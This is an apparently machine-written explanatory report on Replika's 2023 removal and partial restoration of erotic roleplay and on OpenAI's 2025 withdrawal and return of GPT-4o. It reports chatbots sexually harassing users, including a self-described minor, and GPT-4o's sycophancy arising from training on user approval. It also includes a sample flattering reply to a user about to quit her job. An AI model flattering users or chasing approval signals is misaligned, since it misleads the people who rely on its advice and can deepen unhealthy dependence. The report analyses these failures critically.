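# User backlash that restored attachment-forming chatbot behavior: Replika in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2025

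## What happened in the two cases, and which ideas are needed to follow them?

Replika is an app in which people chat with an AI friend that they name and design. In February 2023 Luka, the company that makes it, stopped Replika's chatbots from doing erotic roleplay, in which the user and chatbot act out a sexual scene in text. Tong reports in *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* that the change devastated many users, some of whom considered themselves married to their chatbots. In late March the company restored erotic roleplay, but only for people who had opened an account before 1 February 2023.

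GPT-4o is one of the AI models that have generated answers in ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched a newer model, GPT-5, and began removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT as the new model reached each account. Users protested, and many wrote about GPT-4o as a confidant they had lost. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o again on 13 February 2026 and did not bring it back.

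### The two products

A new Replika user designs an avatar, names it and starts texting. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a user named Butterworth, who made a pink-haired avatar called Lily Rose. Over three years, their relationship went from friendship to romance to sexual roleplay, and they "married" in the app. Then, one day in early February 2023, Lily Rose began to rebuff him. Sexting was a paid feature, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Replika*, so some of the users who lost it were paying customers.

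People use ChatGPT for code, homework, letters and recipes as well as for company. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used it each week in April 2025. ChatGPT is the product, and a model is the trained system that writes its answers. ChatGPT has usually offered several models. GPT-4o (the "o" stands for "omni"), which handles text, sound and images, was released on 13 May 2024, and OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) promised it to both free and paying users. It then stayed the default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). That was longer than any other model, except possibly the original, which Wu left out of the comparison.

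Luka, then, kept its chatbot and blocked one thing the chatbot did. OpenAI kept its product and swapped out the model inside it.

### Warmth, sycophancy, attachment and reliance

A companion chatbot is one that people design or use mainly as a friend, partner or confidant. Replika was designed as a companion, while GPT-4o became one only for users who treated it that way.

Attachment is a bond that a user feels with a particular chatbot, so that losing the chatbot or having it changed causes distress. Researchers disagree about how fast it forms. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reviews work by Banks, who argues that deep attachment can form quickly as users confide in a chatbot and build a shared history with it. Wu reports that Skjuve and colleagues followed 25 Replika users for 12 weeks and found that attachment mostly grew gradually. The group was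 small, and the users differed a good deal from one another.

Warmth is a friendly, caring conversational style. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) also counts validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions as sycophancy.

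People often confuse warmth with sycophancy. Suppose a user writes that she will resign tomorrow to finish her novel, that she has two months of savings, that her sister thinks she is mad, and that only the chatbot understands.

A warm and candid answer might be: "I can see how much this book means to you, and it makes sense to want time for it. I'm worried about having only two months of savings, because novels tend to take much longer than that. Could you ask for shorter hours first? It may also be worth finding out exactly what your sister is afraid of."

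A warm and sycophantic reply might be, "I'm so proud of you. Most people never dare to do this, and the money will come once you commit. Your sister just doesn't see what I see in you."

An example of a cold and candid reply is "Two months of savings will not support you long enough to write a novel. I advise against resigning until you have more savings or a part-time income."

The two candid answers give the same basic advice in different tones. The two warm answers start out sounding alike, but one goes on to encourage her in a direction that could empty her bank account. When a user gives the sycophantic answer a thumbs-up, the click doesn't record whether they are rewarding its kindness or its agreement.

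The sycophantic answer also places the chatbot above the sister, which is relevant to emotional reliance, meaning dependence on a chatbot for emotional support that displaces other people or daily life. A single answer can't establish reliance, because reliance depends on how someone lives. People can also be attached to a chatbot without relying on it in this way, for example if they are very fond of it but still have dinner with friends. The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) gives OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of users show signs of emotional reliance each week. With the April 2025 audience of 500 million, that would be about 750,000 people, though the estimate depends heavily on what OpenAI counts as a sign of reliance.

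OpenAI also tests its models for answers that encourage reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives scores of 0.507 for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 and 0.976 for the October version, where higher is better. OpenAI cautions that the tests are new and that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Still, the August version scored poorly even though protesters found GPT-5 less warm than GPT-4o, so a cooler tone apparently does not guarantee that a model will avoid encouraging reliance.

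### How a company can change a chatbot overnight

A chatbot's character comes from several layers, all of which sit on the company's computers.

The deepest layer is training. Developers start with a model that has learned from a large amount of text, show it examples of good answers, and then score the answers it produces. The score is the reward signal, which makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Training continues after launch. By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o that focused on its personality and helpfulness, so the GPT-4o that people missed in August 2025 was somewhat different from the one launched in May 2024.

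Besides training a model, a company can give it system instructions, often called the system prompt. This is standing text that the company supplies along with the user's messages, and it is quick to edit. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to reduce the effect. It didn't start restoring the older version of the model until Monday, and that took about 24 hours. In January 2026, the company used a system prompt to make a later model, GPT-5.2 Instant, more conversational by default, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

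Filters block or redirect certain kinds of conversation. Motherboard reported that the filters Luka introduced in February 2023 shut down sexual conversations even for users with long romantic histories in the app.

ChatGPT also has a router, which decides which model answers each message. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that sensitive conversations would be sent to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, regardless of which model the user had picked. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o could therefore get a reply from a different model halfway through a conversation.

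Users have no copy of any of this and cannot decline an update the way they might for a program on their own computer. They may not learn what has changed. In the release notes for the sycophantic update, OpenAI described "subtle changes to the way it responds", and it later conceded that the notes gave too little detail.

The chat history remains when the model changes. According to a notice quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), ChatGPT reopened old GPT-4o conversations in August 2025 with GPT-5 answering. There was no transition period. Users returned to months of shared jokes and confidences and found a different model replying. Replika users described something similar. Eugenia Kuyda, the founder and chief executive of Luka, summed up their accounts by saying that after the update "your Replika changed, its personality was gone".

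A company retires a model when it removes it entirely from a product, though the model may still be available elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, developers could still use GPT-4o after February 2026 through the API, which lets them build OpenAI's models into their own software, and business customers kept it in custom chatbots until 3 April. Legacy access lets a limited group of users keep the older version, and both companies chose this arrangement after the first protests.

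### Three channels of user feedback

Companies learn what users want in three quite different ways, and much confusion about these cases comes from treating them as one.

Ratings of single answers are the most immediate form of user feedback. ChatGPT users can give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or choose between two replies side by side. OpenAI has used the thumbs data as a reward signal in training. It also looks at this data in A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare their ratings and usage. A rating captures how an answer felt at that moment, but not later outcomes, such as whether the novelist still had a home in the spring.

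Usage and subscription figures track how often people return, which model they select, and whether they pay. When Altman restored GPT-4o, he said OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to support older models (MacRumors, *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5*, 2025). In January 2026, OpenAI announced the model's second retirement and said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day (OpenAI, 2026). Usage figures count everyone who has access, including people who would never post a complaint. But they don't show why people use a chatbot, so a person who talks to one for six hours a day looks like a satisfied customer whether or not the habit is good for him. They also depend on which models the company offers.

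Organized protest is the only one of the three in which users explain their reasons at length. Keep4o, the campaign to retain or restore GPT-4o, is named after its hashtag, under which Wu collected 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026. But people who post are a self-selected group, one person can post hundreds of times, and a complaint written for an audience may be more dramatic than the feeling behind it.

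The channels can also conflict. In April 2025, users who tried the sycophantic update in A/B tests seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it partly for that reason. Within days, the company was withdrawing it and thanking the people who had spoken up about the problem. Public complaint worked against flattery that ratings had helped to produce. By early 2026, the channels conflicted in a different way, with usage figures supporting GPT-4o's retirement and a campaign opposing it.

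### Timeline

Vice reported that the Italian regulator acted against Replika shortly before users noticed the change. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* covered the wider restoration that followed Altman's first promise.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early February 2023 | Italy's data protection authority orders Replika to stop processing Italians' data; soon afterwards users report that their chatbots refuse erotic roleplay | Vice |
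| Late March 2023 | Luka lets holders of accounts from before 1 February 2023 return to the old version | Motherboard |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o | OpenAI |
| 25 April 2025 | OpenAI completes the rollout of an update that makes GPT-4o more sycophantic | OpenAI |
| 28 April 2025 | OpenAI starts to roll the update back | OpenAI |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI launches GPT-5 and starts removing GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT | Willison |
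| 8 August 2025 | Altman says that subscribers to the Plus plan can keep using GPT-4o | MacRumors |
| Mid-August 2025 | GPT-4o returns to the standard menu for all paying users; Altman promises "plenty of notice" before any future removal | VentureBeat |
| 2 September 2025 | OpenAI announces that it will route sensitive conversations to reasoning models | OpenAI |
| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI adds a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave | OpenAI |
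| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces the second retirement of GPT-4o | OpenAI |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| 17 February 2026 | OpenAI withdraws from the API the version of GPT-4o that tracked ChatGPT's; an older fixed version stays | Wu |

### The question the two cases raise

What happens when these channels favor behavior that a developer has tried to reduce?

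Luka tried to reduce erotic roleplay by installing filters against it. Kuyda's stated reason was that the company did not see how to keep the app unfiltered and also make it "really safe for everyone", according to The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*. Luka may also have had a legal motive because of the Italian order, but the timing alone does not prove it.

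OpenAI's stated reason for removing GPT-4o in August 2025 was convenience. A spokesperson said in VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more* that GPT-5 would replace all the other models so users would not have to pick one for each task. Separately, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* credited GPT-5 with progress in avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance and reducing sycophancy. The work continued that autumn, when the company consulted more than 170 mental health experts, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI was therefore trying to reduce both behaviors, and by its own account the model it removed did worse on them. This does not show that OpenAI removed GPT-4o for that reason, and the spokesperson's explanation mentioned neither behavior.

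The cases also differ in that Luka restored the specific behavior it had blocked, while OpenAI restored an entire model, including its help with creative work, its warmth and whatever sycophancy remained after April. A subscriber who demanded GPT-4o may have wanted only one of these, but restoring the model brought back all of them.

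## Why did Replika remove erotic roleplay in 2023, and what did it restore?

Luka advertised erotic roleplay in the year before it blocked the feature. That advertising makes the removal harder to explain, and it is a large part of why users were so angry.

### From a memorial to a paid romance

Replika grew out of a chatbot memorial to Eugenia Kuyda's friend Roman Mazurenko. PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* recounts that after a car killed him in Moscow, Kuyda fed his messages into a neural network to make a chatbot that could imitate his writing. Luka launched Replika in 2017. Early users chatted with a cute egg and could pay extra for conversations that Kuyda says clinical psychologists designed. Most of the emotional dialogue was scripted.

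According to New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams*, people started using the app for sex almost immediately, and Luka added features to suit them. Kuyda dates the shift toward romance to around 2018, when Luka developed a system that generated its own replies. She has said that the company considered limiting romance then, but decided against it because users said romantic conversations helped with loneliness and sadness (The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings*). If that is right, March 2023 was the second time user feedback kept romance in Replika, but the only source for the earlier episode is Kuyda, speaking about five years later.

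Kuyda told Motherboard that by early 2023 a generative model was writing 80 to 90 percent of the conversation, and that the chatbots sometimes pushed romantic exchanges further on their own. A company can't read generated text before users see it, the way it can read a script.

Luka also charged for romance. A free account kept the chatbot as a friend. For $69.99 a year, the user could make it a girlfriend, boyfriend or spouse, with flirting, sexting and erotic roleplay. In early February 2023, Lincoln Daily News' *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data* put the app's revenue from paid extras at about $2 million a month.

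PC Gamer's writer remembered seeing Replika ads on social media in late 2022 that promised "NSFW pics" (not suitable for work) and "hot roleplay". Subscribers' chatbots could send "spicy selfies", pictures of a body in lingerie with no face. One user worked out that they came from a stock of illustrations sorted by skin color and pose. For months only female chatbots could send them, and Kuyda told New York Magazine that ads with female avatars brought in more subscribers than ads with male ones.

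Luka has played all this down. A representative told PC Gamer that a single ad focused on romance had run for less than two weeks. The magazine's writer thought this understated both the number of ads and their reach. Kuyda told Reuters that she didn't consider the selfies sexual, because the avatars were not fully naked. But Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, said in the same article, which Kitco carried, that Luka put more emphasis on sexual content once it saw that this could increase subscriptions. Rodichev now runs another chatbot company, so he isn't a neutral witness, but the price list supports his account.

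### The complaints of January 2023

In January 2023, a month before users protested that their chatbots had gone cold, others were complaining about unwanted sexual advances from theirs. Vice's *‘My AI Is Sexually Harassing Me’* (2023) found dozens of one-star reviews in Apple's App Store from people who said that Replika flirted too aggressively or sent sexual messages they couldn't switch off. One reviewer who described sexual messages claimed to be a minor. Such complaints went back almost two years, though many of the reviews were from that month.

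L.C. Kent, who downloaded the app in 2021, said his chatbot insisted it could see him naked. When he told it he was uncomfortable, it seemed to get worse, and he deleted the app. Vice's reporter tried Replika for about a month, and it proposed romantic roleplay several times before the reporter had paid for anything, although Luka was supposed to limit romance to paying users.

These reviews establish that a fair number of people received unwanted advances over a long period, but not how common the advances were. Most reviews of the app were positive, and people write one-star reviews because something went wrong.

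Kent, one of the people who complained, asked Luka to label sexual content clearly and let users opt in. Another, a woman whom Vice called "S", had survived a rape and said her first Replika told her it had dreamed of raping her. She began training it to be kinder, eventually tried a sexual roleplay with it, and found it gentle in a way she had never known in real life. She thought sexual content should stay available to those who wanted it but shouldn't be the default. Luka then removed the feature for everyone, which neither of them had asked for.

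### What Italy ordered

Press reports of tests on Replika prompted Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, to act on 2 February 2023. Most of the reasons in its *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) concern children.

Replika asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender, but did not check their age. Even when users said they were underage, the app didn't block the conversation, and the chatbot kept giving replies that the Garante called clearly at odds with the protection owed to children. The age rules were also inconsistent, since the app stores rated Replika for people over 17, while Luka's own terms banned only those under 13 and required parental permission for anyone under 18.

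The Garante was also worried about emotionally vulnerable adults. Luka marketed Replika as a way to calm anxiety, manage stress and improve mood, and the authority reasoned that a product that affects mood could increase the risks for people who are already fragile. It also found that the privacy policy failed to explain how Luka used personal data, and that Luka could not rely on a contract with children, because Italian law does not let children make this kind of contract.

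The Garante ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy immediately and to report within 20 days what it had done. It warned of criminal penalties and of fines under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Sloboden Pečat's *Italy has banned an American AI company from collecting personal data* puts the maximum fine at €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

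A chatbot can't answer messages without processing them, so the Garante's order was in practice a ban. Luka treated it as one and cut off access from Italy. But the order didn't require Luka to remove erotic roleplay, in Italy or anywhere else.

### The filter arrives

Users found out about the change by talking to their chatbots. At the start of February, Replikas that had readily joined in sexual scenes began to answer with lines like "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." Luka published no patch notes for the change. Someone claiming to be Kuyda had mentioned "additional safety measures and filters" on Reddit, without giving details. Some users heard that erotic roleplay was "dead" from a Facebook group administrator, who said the news came from Luka.

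For a while, it was unclear whether Replika had removed erotic roleplay. When Vice tested the app, its chatbot mostly deflected requests for sex one Tuesday but suggested a make-out session the next day. The app had stopped sending "spicy selfies."

The filter seems to have affected much besides sex. According to The Decoder, users said it interrupted relationship talk that wasn't erotic, and some said their Replikas no longer seemed to remember who they were. TheGamer reported that a non-verbal autistic girl who used the app with filters already on still noticed the difference. Her parent took the app away because the girl "misses her friend" too much.

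These are users' own reports. PC Gamer's writer heard many complaints that ordinary conversation had become worse, but had no older version for comparison. Still, Luka's representative conceded that the company had found several bugs in the new filters, and said it had quickly fixed them. Luka was also moving to a new conversation model around this time, so some users may have blamed the filter for changes caused by the new model.

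In a Reddit reply that Vice quoted, one user wrote that the change was "like losing a best friend". Andrew McCarroll, who had started using Replika with his wife's blessing while she was unwell, said that Luka had "basically lobotomized" his companion. Users posted eulogies, looked for ways around the filter, demanded refunds (some got them) and left one-star reviews. PC Gamer reported that the app's Google Play rating had fallen to 3.3.

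Moderators of the main Replika forum on Reddit posted suicide-prevention resources. Vice saw links to suicide hotlines there, and PC Gamer and Longreads also reported the post. The people who read the forum most closely were therefore alarmed about some of its members. We can't tell from the post how many were in danger or how long the distress lasted, and researchers have since tried to measure this in other ways.

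### Why did Luka do it?

Most outsiders blamed the Italian order, citing the timing. The Conversation's *I tried the Replika AI companion* noted that within days of the order, users in all countries began reporting that erotic roleplay had disappeared. The Decoder treated the link as obvious, because other European countries could have followed Italy under the same privacy law.

Kuyda told Reuters that the decision had nothing to do with Italy or with investors, and said elsewhere that the filter had been in the works long before the order. The order's content gives her some support, because Luka could have obeyed it by blocking Italy, which it did. A worldwide filter makes sense as a response to the Garante only if Luka feared what other regulators might do next, which is plausible but a guess about motive.

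Luka's letters to the regulator complicate her denial. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), issued after its full investigation, summarizes a letter of 31 March 2023 in which Luka asked the authority to lift the ban. Luka listed steps it had taken "with specific reference to the Garante's decision", including limiting sexual conversations to users who had been active on 1 February 2023. In June, Luka went further and promised Italians a paid version with romance but no sex.

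Kuyda said publicly that the clean-up was unrelated to Italy, while her company privately presented the restrictions to the Italian regulator as part of its answer. These statements don't necessarily conflict, because a company that wants a ban lifted will mention every helpful change it has made, whatever the reason for it. The letters show that Luka found the restriction useful in dealing with the regulator, but not why it introduced the filter.

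Others attribute the removal to complaints about harassment. According to a Washington Post report reposted by Prasashan, Luka scaled back the sexual content "amid complaints" that the chatbot was sexually aggressive, and the Mozilla Foundation gave a similar account. This fits well with safety as a motive, because a chatbot that keeps propositioning people who have said no is a safety problem. But the complaints don't explain why Luka acted in February 2023, after nearly two years of them. They were also connected to the Garante's order, which cited app store reviews about sexually inappropriate content among its reasons.

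Replika's training may have contributed to those complaints. Luka told the Garante that it refined its model using snippets of conversation and users' reactions to them, such as "like", "love" or "offensive". If people who enjoyed sexual replies rated them highly, training could have made those replies more likely for people who had never asked for them, though it is unknown whether this happened at Replika.

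Kuyda gave two reasons for the removal. She said she never meant Replika for sex. The Mazurenko story makes this believable as an account of 2017, but it is much less convincing for 2022, when Luka was selling sexting by subscription and advertising it on TikTok. She also said Luka couldn't make an unfiltered model safe for everyone, which the January complaints support.

By July 2023 she was giving a slightly broader reason. In *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts*, Kahn (2023) reports her saying that the change was needed to make the chatbots safe and commercially acceptable for most users. By her own account, then, commercial considerations played a part, even if no investor had demanded the change. Reuters had noted in March that many venture capital firms avoid pornography, and two Replika board members from such firms did not respond to its questions about the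 change.

Luka probably had several reasons to restrict erotic roleplay, and the Italian order probably made doing so more urgent. Kuyda says the company planned the filter before the order, but her word is the only evidence so far. A dated internal plan would show whether she is right.

### What came back in March

On 24 March 2023, Kuyda announced on Facebook and Reddit that anyone who had signed up before 1 February could now use the app's settings to switch their Replika back to the conversational models of January. This restored the whole earlier chatbot, including erotic roleplay and the personality that users said the update had taken away.

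Her stated reason was the harm done to existing users. She wrote that the only way to make up for their loss was to give them "their partners back exactly the way they were". She didn't claim that Luka had solved the safety problem, which fits with the cutoff date. Luka didn't offer the restored version to people who joined later, because they had no partner from January to lose. In effect, the company preserved existing attachments and tried to avoid creating new ones of the same kind.

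Press accounts disagree about what Replika restored, partly because of Luka. In Business Insider's *An AI company brought back a feature to restore their chatbot's 'personalities'*, Kuyda said that Replika would "continue to not support any erotic content going forward". The story originally said that Replika had restored erotic roleplay, and Business Insider corrected it on 30 March.

Taken literally, the correction would mislead readers about what older users received. Travis Butterworth, whose chatbot "wife" Lily Rose had rebuffed him in February, told Tong that he switched the old version back on on 25 March and found her instantly sexual again. On 31 March, one day after the correction, Luka told the Garante that it had limited sexual conversations to users active on 1 February, which means those users could still have them. The best explanation is that Luka had stopped offering erotic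 roleplay as a feature but let one group keep a version that allowed it.

On the Saturday, Kuyda told Tong that only a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had taken the option to switch back so far. Replika claimed 2 million total users that month, so each percentage point would be about 20,000 people if nearly all of them were eligible.

The figure somewhat supports Kuyda's claim that only a small portion of users had treated Replika as a sexual outlet. But a count after one day is weak evidence, because many users can't have heard the news yet, and those who had already quit in disgust weren't opening their settings.

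Butterworth was delighted to have Lily Rose back, but he now worried that she would become an obsolete model that the developers forgot.

### Replika since 2023

The episode doesn't seem to have hurt Replika's business much. The company claimed 250,000 paying subscribers in March 2023 and 500,000 by July, along with 2 million active users, according to Kahn. Both sets of numbers come from the company and may not count the same things, so subscriptions may not have actually doubled, but the numbers show no sign of a mass departure.

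When Kuyda announced the restoration, she also promised a separate romance app, which Luka would develop with relationship experts and psychologists. By July 2023 Luka had created Blush, a spinoff for people who want a romantic or sexual relationship with a chatbot. This moved that demand to another product and kept the main app tamer for new users.

The Italian case took much longer. In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend its ban if Luka met conditions that included an age gate, a clearer privacy policy and a way for users to flag inappropriate replies. It did not require Luka to remove sexual content. After completing its investigation, the Garante fined Luka €5 million, which it announced on 19 May 2025 in *AI* (2025).

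The Garante based its decision on findings that, on 2 February 2023, Luka had not identified a legal basis for its uses of personal data, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no way of checking users' ages. Luka had argued that an age gate existed before the order and that all adult content was behind a paywall. The Garante also found that the newer age check was still easy to get around: after a failed attempt, a child browsing in incognito mode could register again with another email address and date of birth. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trains its model, and Luka's appeal against the decision was pending at the time of the announcement.

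The Garante fined Luka for breaking data protection rules, not for offering erotic roleplay or making users dependent, though people sometimes cite those as the reasons. It did consider the missing age check serious in large part because children risked receiving sexual replies.

The challenge in the United States focused more directly on attachment. In January 2025, three advocacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate Luka. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) describes their claim that Replika's marketing and design are both deceptive. *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) reports the allegation that the marketing targets vulnerable people. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the three groups, called Replika "a manipulative platform engineered to exploit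 users for their time, money, and personal data".

Kuyda had told Kahn nearly the opposite in 2023. She said that Replika relies on subscriptions, so it has no need to maximize time in the app, and that it nudges users to go out and see other people. The complaint consists of campaigners' allegations, which prove nothing by themselves. But a subscription business still needs people to renew, and someone who thinks of a chatbot as a spouse has a strong reason to renew.

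Replika's current policy on sexual content is hard to determine. The clearest statement of it is still the one Luka gave the Garante in 2023, that users active on 1 February of that year could have sexual conversations but newer users could not. However, *I tell him everything that I do* (Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues), which uses Replika forum posts collected in May 2024, mentions that the chatbots' ability to produce explicit content had recently changed again, so the 2023 rule may no longer be in force.

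## How does user approval train a chatbot toward flattery and attachment?

Luka told the Garante that users' reactions to Replika's messages helped it refine its model, but outsiders know little else about that process. OpenAI has explained its training in more detail, largely because an update to GPT-4o went badly wrong in April 2025 and the company published two reports about it.

### How several reward signals become one score

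In the second report, OpenAI describes how it updates a ChatGPT model. The model first trains on examples of good answers from people or existing models, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model's answers are scored, and each scored answer leads to a small adjustment to the model. Over many prompts, these adjustments add up to what users experience as a personality.

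The score combines several reward signals. OpenAI considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its Model Spec, and whether users like them. Developers have to decide how much each signal counts. A new answer has no user ratings yet, so developers usually train a second model on past ratings to predict how people would rate it.

An invented example shows why the weights matter. A developer uses only two signals to score answers to the user who wants to resign and finish her novel on two months of savings. The main signal covers accuracy, helpfulness and safety, and the other predicts thumbs ratings. The candid answer, which warns her about the money, scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on the other. The flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

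Let w be the weight on thumbs data, so that the main signal has the remaining weight, 1 − w. The totals are:

- candid answer: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w
- flattering answer: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The two are equal when 0.7w = 0.2, which gives a w of about 0.29. Above that, the flattering answer wins.

| Weight on thumbs data (w) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
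| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

At a weight of 0.3, training now pushes the model toward flattery, even though the main signal still makes up 70 percent of the score and ranks the candid answer higher. The push from this one prompt is weak because the totals are close. But if users tend to reward flattery on many kinds of question, training repeats the push each time.

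The tipping point also depends on how well the main signal detects flattery. If it gives the flattering answer 0.7 instead of 0.6, that answer's total becomes 0.7 + 0.2w, and it wins once w exceeds about 0.17. The same 0.2 weight on thumbs data that was safe before would now favor flattery.

Real training uses more signals than this example, and OpenAI's reports don't include the weights. The example shows only that adding a modest user-approval signal can change which answer scores higher, even when the developer keeps every other signal.

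### What went wrong in April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on 24 April and finished the next day. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, fresher data and improvements to memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

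OpenAI's diagnosis resembles the invented example. The company believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers, and that this had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

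OpenAI called this an early assessment and hedged it with "may" and "likely". In its first report, published a few days earlier, OpenAI was vaguer. It said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data before the April update. Willison was surprised that the company seemed to be using the data this way for the first time, after collecting it for a couple of years. But the first report describes teaching models with thumbs feedback as the company's normal practice, so the April update may have added a new signal to an existing one.

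OpenAI's tests before launch did not catch the problem. Its offline evaluations, which are test questions run without users, and its A/B tests generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered high-stakes subjects, such as suicide and health, and direct harm by malicious users. None of the launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec included an instruction to avoid it. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

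That left what the company informally calls "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to a new model to see how it behaves. Some testers thought the model felt slightly off, and others were concerned about its changed tone and style.

A few experts were uneasy about the GPT-4o update, but it had done well in evaluations and A/B tests. OpenAI launched it because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the evaluations and A/B tests over the experts' "vibe checks".

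The A/B test was also a poor check on this update because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn users' approval and then tested it partly by measuring that approval. A model that has learned to collect thumbs-ups will do well on such a test whether its answers have improved or only become more flattering. The expert testers used a different standard, so they could notice changes that the ratings were unable to reveal.

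### How users exposed the fault

Users complained almost immediately. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes one who mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told that the idea "has potential". OpenAI monitored usage, user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and started the rollback on Monday 28 April.

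Users both rewarded the flattery and helped to expose it, so their preferences don't seem to consistently favor sycophancy.

One possible explanation is that people rate answers to their own questions, where praise is pleasant and may seem deserved, but often start complaining when they see the same praise given to a terrible idea. Audience size may also matter, because only a small group saw the update in the A/B test, while it was available to hundreds of millions of people afterwards. The complainers may also have been unusual. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated the update, and the quieter majority may have been content with it.

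OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior or personality as grounds for blocking its launch, even if the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first report also included a promise to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when collecting feedback. This would help with the novelist, who may be delighted with the flattering answer in April and furious about it in June. It would help much less with someone who becomes attached to a flattering chatbot, drifts away from friends, and remains satisfied, because long-term satisfaction is still user approval measured at a later date.

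### The version called HH

To report what happened inside OpenAI, Hill, Valentino-DeVries and their New York Times colleagues interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously.

Engineers had created many candidates for the April update and narrowed them down to a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. One of these, which staff called HH, stood out in A/B tests. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

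The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then did its vibe check. One member said the team thought HH seemed off because it pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI released HH anyway.

The employees' account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both could be literally true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal testing. But if the employees are right, the launch looks much less like an oversight and more like a decision to trust the metrics over people who had correctly identified the problem.

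The two accounts also differ in how firmly they attribute the problem to user feedback. According to the newspaper, OpenAI's teams examined HH and found that they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. OpenAI's report lists this as one of several contributing factors. Neither account mentions anyone testing this directly by training the same update without the thumbs signal and comparing the results.

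The employees' claim about return visits is plausible but comes without numbers. OpenAI confirms that its A/B tests include "usage patterns" but doesn't say in its reports how this update affected them. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. He recalled that this was controversial at the time, but by April 2025 daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure. A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said OpenAI looks at whether people return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. It is reasonable to want to know that, but people also come back to a chatbot because it flatters them.

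After withdrawing HH, OpenAI restored a version from late March, which staff called GG. GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, made the model too sycophantic and annoying. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in math, science and coding. The rollback removed the worst version of GPT-4o, but everyone who used ChatGPT's default model still got a milder form of the same problem.

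### Do people prefer flattering answers?

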